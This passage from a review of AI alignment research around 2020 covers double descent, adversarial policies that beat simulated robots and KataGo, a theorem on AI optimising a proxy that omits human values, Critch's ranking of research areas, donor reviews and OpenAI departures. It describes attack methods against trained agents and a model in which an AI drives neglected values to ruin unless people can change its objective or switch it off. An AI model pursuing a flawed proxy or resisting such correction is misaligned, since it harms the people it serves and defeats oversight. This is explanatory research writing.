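Later work has mostly continued to explain double descent through variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, attributes double descent largely to variance and treats it as consistent with the bias-variance decomposition. It also warns that double descent does not mean larger models always do better. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, looked at individual examples and found that squared bias and variance are roughly equal on those that an ensemble classifies correctly. The trade-off between bias and variance that is absent across large model sizes therefore also seems to be absent across individual examples.

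Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested the averaging idea on CIFAR-10 with every training label random. The best possible prediction then gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which scores 2.303 on their error measure. Near the threshold, single networks were confidently wrong, with an average score of 8.659, which corresponds to giving the recorded label a typical probability of about 1 in 5,800. An ensemble scored 2.303, but its members also trained by a different method, with added noise, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary networks instead, at 20% label noise, they needed at least 32 of them before the error stopped rising between the two widths they compared.

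A dissenting paper, *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025), hypothesizes that the curve appears only when researchers combine two kinds of complexity, such as the size of each tree and the number of trees, on one axis. This resembles Shah's earlier complaint about the decision trees. The hypothesis could well be true of trees, but it is harder to apply to Yang and colleagues' experiments, which varied only width.

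The Yang paper also reports tests on photographs spoiled by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Most of the extra error came from bias, which was lower in deeper networks. Nicholas, who summarised the paper for AN #129, inferred that larger models should become more robust, which would make powerful AI systems safer. The inference is reasonable for blur and bad weather, but it may not hold for inputs chosen to fool the network.

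### Adversarial policies

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained policies solely to beat one particular opponent. Gleave discussed the work in the first episode of AXRP, which AN #130 covered. The opponents were simulated robots that had learned games such as a football penalty shootout by playing against earlier versions of each other for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long. They could influence an opponent only by moving their own bodies, and could not alter its inputs directly or look inside its network.

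The adversarial goalkeeper never stands up. It lies on the ground and twitches, and the kicker fails even to kick the ball towards the goal. In a later re-implementation, described in Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the goalkeeper won 81% of games. For comparison, goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won 30–50% of the time in the original study, because a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker doesn't score.

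A clearer example is the game You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Random or motionless blockers win less than 1% of the time. Gleave and colleagues' attacker collapsed in a heap without touching the runner and won 86% of games. The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing that input at a typical starting value.

| Blocker's win rate | Normal runner | Blindfolded runner |
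|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

A runner that can't see does worse against an ordinary blocker but almost always beats the adversarial one, so the attack works through what the runner sees. The table also shows that which blocker is better depends on the runner.

"A beats B" need not be transitive, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Shah gave an easily constructed example, a policy that plays well but gives up whenever its opponent makes a certain gesture. It beats many good players but loses to a very weak one that knows the gesture. The experiments suggest that ordinary training can also produce such cases, and that more competent agents do not reliably beat less competent ones. Testing an agent against normal opponents may therefore reveal little about its worst case, even if it has a long record of wins.

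The attack also took little compute. Gleave told Filan on AXRP that the experiments run on a desktop PC in under 24 hours. Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the researchers then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new attacker had to win differently, by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that repeated rounds of such training might help.

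Even a system that is superhuman on average can be vulnerable to adversarial policies, as the clumsy simulated robots were. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attacker that beats KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, by using stones that form a ring. It works even when KataGo searches up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training, but according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker still won 56% of games against a defended version that searched 65,536 positions per move. This was a lower rate than against the undefended program, so the training seems to have reduced the vulnerability without eliminating it.

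### Omitted goals

An agent can also fail because its objective is wrong, however well it plays. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the NeurIPS 2020 paper that led AN #131, models this kind of failure. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute requires less of another. The person gives the AI a proxy utility, an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the AI increases this proxy for as long as it can.

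The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Suppose three attributes share a budget of 12, none can go below zero, and the person's utility is the sum of the attributes' square roots. An even split gives the highest possible utility, √4 + √4 + √4 = 6. An AI whose proxy omits the third attribute allocates 6 to each of the other two and nothing to the third, for a true utility of 2√6, or about 4.9. That is 18% below the best outcome, but hardly a catastrophe. A person who started with nothing would still be much better off with this AI.

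The catastrophe requires a further condition, that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under that condition, the second theorem shows that any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. If the third attribute in the example can instead drop to −88, and each unit below zero reduces utility by one, the AI has 100 units to divide between the other two. They contribute 2√50, or about 14, so total utility is about −74. A lower floor would reduce the total further, without limit.

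The theorem also requires that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds if the value of each attribute and the resources it uses don't depend on the levels of the others, every unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

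Because the proof assumes nothing about how the AI works, it covers training methods that nobody has invented yet. No experiment could do this. The results of Yang and colleagues apply only to the networks they trained, and an attack on KataGo proves a weakness only in KataGo. But the theorem doesn't help decide whether a real system meets its conditions. Someone would have to find out how low the neglected attributes can go, and whether the system would optimise hard enough, for long enough, to take them there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose proxy includes advertising revenue but omits community well-being because it is so hard to measure. The example is plausible, but their graph of well-meant engagement gone wrong comes from the model, not from data about users.

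One of the paper's two remedies is to make the AI hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This works perfectly in the paper's model, but it requires the AI to protect a long list of things that nobody has managed to write down.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the AI off. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because an AI might do enormous damage for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. The safest choice in that case is to switch it off at once. But if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee an improvement by always basing the proxy on the attributes where a small increase would help most.

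Combining the remedies does better still. If the attributes in the square-root example start at 9, 1 and 2, utility is 5.41. The person names the attributes with the most and the least to gain from extra resources, here the second and the first. The AI holds the third constant and evens out the first two at 5 each, which raises utility to 5.89. The next round evens out one of these with the third, giving 3.5, 5 and 3.5 and a utility of 5.98. Further rounds approach the optimum of 6, though the person never names more than two attributes at a time. This depends on the AI letting the person change its objective. Flo, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, suspected that frequent updates would help with that too.

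## Judgments about the field: Critch's ranking, the year-end reviews and the OpenAI departures

Andrew Critch thought that alignment research concentrated too much on cases with one person and one AI, such as the model of omitted goals. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten areas of AI research by how much they might contribute to existential safety. The essay was the lead item in AN #128. It grew out of two years' work on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a longer report by Critch and David Krueger that examines 29 research directions.

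### Why alignment might not be enough

Critch expected that if researchers learned to build powerful AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted, developers would come under strong economic and political pressure to sell them, and many people and institutions would soon have one. Events would then move too quickly for people to monitor. It would become harder to understand what was going on in the world and to hold the economy accountable for keeping people happy and alive. Algorithms would have to do some of the governing, and Critch did not think existing law was ready for this. He also thought it a terrible idea to leave the problem to future AI systems, because people who had not worked on it would be in a poor position to check the answers.

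The number of systems matters too. Suppose an operation, such as an AI system making a decision, happens a million times, and each time could cause a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, we need to be about 99.99994% sure that each operation won't cause one to be just 55% sure that none of them will.

In 2011 Critch came to believe that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, but AI researchers told him it was too soon to think about that. By 2020 many alignment researchers seemed to him to be saying the same about how AI systems would fit into society.

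### Governance demands

A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society. Examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not lead to human extinction." Critch saw Twitter's civic integrity policy as the company's response to a governance demand from its employees and the public.

Critch wanted computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions. Lawmakers and professional bodies usually impose a requirement only if they believe it is achievable. Companies can call a demand unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years away, but this is harder once the technique exists. When one company meets a demand, its competitors also find it harder to say that nobody can. Critch called this legitimizing the demand. He warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were, even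 if doing so would help the cause.

Critch gave his lowest scores to preference learning and to robustness outside the training conditions because companies already have good reasons to fund both. Advertisers want to know what people prefer, and a technology company can't roll out a product that stops working when conditions change. He argued that more progress in these areas would mostly bring AI products to market sooner. He said on the Alignment Forum, with some trepidation, that alignment research in general had the same drawback, since faster deployment leaves less time to negotiate treaties on AI.

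The table gives his scores out of ten. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from working in the area.

| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Holding AI systems and their makers responsible | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Making AI decisions understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 6 |
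| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | Making AI decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding unintended damage | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 |
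| Robustness | Coping with unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch called his estimates "entirely subjective". A low score can also reflect a mixture of good and bad effects. He gave agent foundations a 3 for helpfulness because he thought carefully aimed work could be extremely helpful, but a deep understanding of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate the public, or help someone build a powerful decision-making system that is bad for humanity. He still rated it the best subject on the list for learning to question one's assumptions. Researchers who chose topics by the helpfulness scores alone would skip both theories of agency described earlier.

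The high scores depend heavily on how institutions might use the research. Interpretability lets developers inspect their own systems, but Critch thought its most important use might be between institutions. Companies and governments that run on AI could become opaque to each other, making it hard for them to cooperate. Accountability scored well mainly because people who learn to hold AI systems accountable will probably start to do the same with technology companies. Human-robot interaction got a 6 because researchers in it have to think about real people, and Critch wanted much of the AI field to move into it.

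Critch's own research shows how hard the social problems can be. In the arrangement he discussed in his AXRP episode, people with mistaken beliefs lose influence over a shared AI system. Everyone would have agreed to this in advance, but a demand for fairness could well rule it out. Shah reported that Critch hoped this work, called negotiable reinforcement learning, would encourage more research on how people with different beliefs can share control of AI.

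### The case for working on alignment anyway

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, questioned the premise about incentives. If a company releases a product once its reliability and speed add up to 10 points, it might release one with 6 points for reliability and 4 for speed. If research raises reliability to 7, the company can release at a speed of 3, so the product arrives sooner but is also more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that companies effectively wait for a fixed level of it. In that case, better research changes little besides the release date. Neither offered data on how companies decide, and the answer probably differs between a chatbot and a car.

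Christiano also thought that Critch had missed the most straightforward argument for alignment. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, and this could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Alignment reduces that risk directly by giving developers better control over what their systems try to do. Filan similarly argued that alignment may be necessary for existential safety even if it isn't sufficient.

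Christiano expected existing institutions to do much to solve the social problems. A method for aligning an AI system with one person could also align it with a company or a government, and systems representing different people could interact through markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions needed to improve, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them.

Critch answered that making everyone more powerful does not make society healthier, and may hasten its destruction. He thought AI systems have to fit into society as well as serve their users, which requires them to be transparent, visibly beneficial and visibly fair. Otherwise people would fight over what the systems were doing. He thought problems of this kind were more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than individual systems whose goals differ from those of their users or makers.

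Shah found a problem in Critch's plan. Most governance demands will be for a property that people can describe in words but not in code, such as fairness. Shah gave the example of language systems that almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. To meet such a demand, developers must work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The training step relies on preference learning techniques, and the last step is robustness. These two areas, which are at the bottom of Critch's table, are therefore among the main tools for meeting the demands at the centre of his argument.

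This objection is strong because it accepts nearly everything Critch wanted. It doesn't fully defend the two areas, since companies might pay for the research anyway. But company funding would only make the areas well funded, which Critch scored separately. It wouldn't make their results unhelpful.

Shah had earlier estimated a 10% chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing about it. He put it that low mainly because he thought existing incentives were strong, so he and Critch might agree about the incentives and differ mainly over governance. Even so, 10% is a large risk. Critch later wrote of getting total existential risk below 3% or 1%, and Shah's estimate for alignment failure alone is higher than that.

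Other readers questioned whether governance demands were a good guide. Filan pointed out that many are unjust or ineffective, as when established companies capture a regulator and use the rules to keep competitors out. He also objected to Critch's praise for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, arguing that a government that can control companies will not necessarily do so in the public's interest. Critch replied that he valued the GDPR for starting a process, and he agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands.

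Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that technology was holding regulation back. Makers of medical devices must document how they develop and test a product, and a regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market. Governments could require the same of companies that build powerful AI without waiting for any advance in interpretability or fairness. This seems right about oversight of how companies work, though an auditor who wants to know why a system made a particular decision still needs that research.

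Vanessa Kosoy said the choice between the two kinds of research depends on how fast each would progress without extra help, how hard each is, whether the social problem can be solved before the technical one, and how bad the future would be if AI served only a small elite. She was not convinced that social problems should come first, and asked for more detailed arguments on these points.

### Priorities in 2026

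Opinion among AI safety leaders has since moved some way towards Critch. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security answered questions about where the field should put more effort. Forty-three wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly against more work on takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032.

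Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

However, Critch's top areas were all technical, and his plan was for computer scientists to make regulation feasible. The respondents favoured people who deal directly with governments and companies, which is closer to what Christiano and Holtman had suggested. They were also choosing where to add resources, so they may have ranked technical research low only because it already had plenty. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them essays promoting the most popular answer. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

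### Larks's review

AN #130 recommended a review of the whole field by a writer who posts as Larks. It was his fifth annual review, written to help donors choose between organisations. Larks, who had a background in institutional investment, assessed the organisations much as an analyst assesses companies. He summarised what each had published between December 2019 and November 2020, compared that output with its budget, and considered how urgently it needed money.

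In the last step, he divided each organisation's cash and pledged funding by its planned spending for 2021. The table includes BERI, a charity founded by Critch that supports university research groups.

| Organisation | Spent in 2020 | Cash and pledges | Planned for 2021 | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $7.5 million | $13.4 million | $6.5 million | 2.1 |
| CHAI | $1.65 million | $3.9 million | $2.2 million | 1.8 |
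| BERI | $3.1 million | $2.4 million | $2.5 million | About 1 |
| Ought | $1.2 million | $3.1 million | $1.4 million | 2.2 |
| AI Impacts | $0.3 million | $0.19 million | $0.2 million | 0.95 |

Larks put his conclusions in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own first. He planned a significant donation to CHAI because he thought that, of the places doing first-class technical research, it could make the best use of more money. He would probably give to BERI, and he would give again to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects that individual donors would struggle to find. He wrote that much of the best work came from places such as DeepMind and OpenAI that had little use for small donations.

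The method favours organisations that publish. Larks thought MIRI had good people and a good record, but it kept most of its research private, and he wasn't willing to back a large organisation for years without tangible evidence. His caution soon looked sensible. Just after the review came out, MIRI announced that its main line of research since 2017 had not made much progress, which nobody could have learned from its published papers, and that it would change direction.

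Larks also missed some public work. His review covers Cartesian frames but not infra-Bayesianism, although MIRI named both as its most interesting public work of the year. When a reader asked about the omission a year later, he agreed that the theory did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and said he might add it.

Reviews like this also depend on the reviewer's taste. Larks regarded worries about biased algorithms as essentially political and thought the GDPR had done harm, so he found Critch "a little credulous" about fairness. A reviewer with Critch's views would have valued some of the same papers quite differently. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for drawing conclusions as well as summarising, and asked donors to fund technical work that really advances the understanding of how to build beneficial AI.

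### The bibliographic database

The other review in AN #130 was a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Riedel and Deibel (2020) published the first version of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* on 22 December. They wanted it to help donors assess organisations and to serve as a basis for later projects, such as a regularly updated review of the field.

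Riedel and Deibel tried to make the database complete only for conventional research from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant focus on safety, which came to about 360 items. About 570 more came from earlier years, less traditional formats and other sources that they did not try to cover completely. Most of the labour went into contacting authors and classifying their work.

Shah recommended the database to anyone who wanted a sense of the people and organisations in technical AI safety. It is less reliable as a measure of ideas. The Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism sequences first appeared as forum posts, which the database was not meant to cover completely. It was also limited to research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, which probably excluded much of the work on double descent, even if that work is useful to safety researchers.

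Larks used the database to compare how often other researchers cited each organisation. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had by far the most citations for non-technical work on AI safety, and CHAI came second for technical work. He gave third place for technical work to both MIRI and OpenAI, so either they tied or he made a mistake. Citations take years to build up and are a poor guide to who still works at an organisation.

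### The departures from OpenAI

Larks described OpenAI as one of the leading laboratories working towards artificial general intelligence, with a significant focus on safety. He was pleased that its safety team was so productive and recommended applying for a job there. Days later, on 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the direction of research with Ilya Sutskever.

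The announcement named nobody else who was leaving, but said that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wished Amodei and his co-founders well and looked forward to working with them. Earlier that month, Amodei had told staff that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

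The project was Anthropic, which its founders announced in 2021. They included Amodei and his sister Daniela, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Ben Mann, all from OpenAI. Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell made the same move around this time. Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 but did not join Anthropic, and later founded the Alignment Research Center.

These departures soon made Larks's assessment out of date. He had summarised six pieces of OpenAI research. Four had Brown, Henighan or Christiano as the lead author or one of two authors, and all three researchers left within weeks. Larks had noticed that organisations are far more willing to tell him about people joining than about people leaving. Past papers are good evidence of what a group of researchers can do, but donors and job applicants also need to know whether the group will stay.

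OpenAI did not say why Amodei was leaving. The only difference it mentioned was the balance between products and research. In the same announcement, it said it was bringing its research, products and safety work closer together. Mira Murati took charge of research, products and partnerships, with safety as a key part of the job. She argued that using models carefully in products would give OpenAI experience of deploying them safely. Altman said the company's focus on safety research had never been stronger. Some outsiders were not reassured, and one reader on LessWrong took the departures as a sign that OpenAI was making AI risk worse.

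In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI because he opposed commercial products or because of its deal with Microsoft. He said that he had been involved in commercialising GPT-3 himself. He cared about how a company handles such products and deals, and he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. This account only loosely fits OpenAI's remark about research and products, and it suggests a deeper disagreement about how to run an AI company than either side admitted in December 2020.
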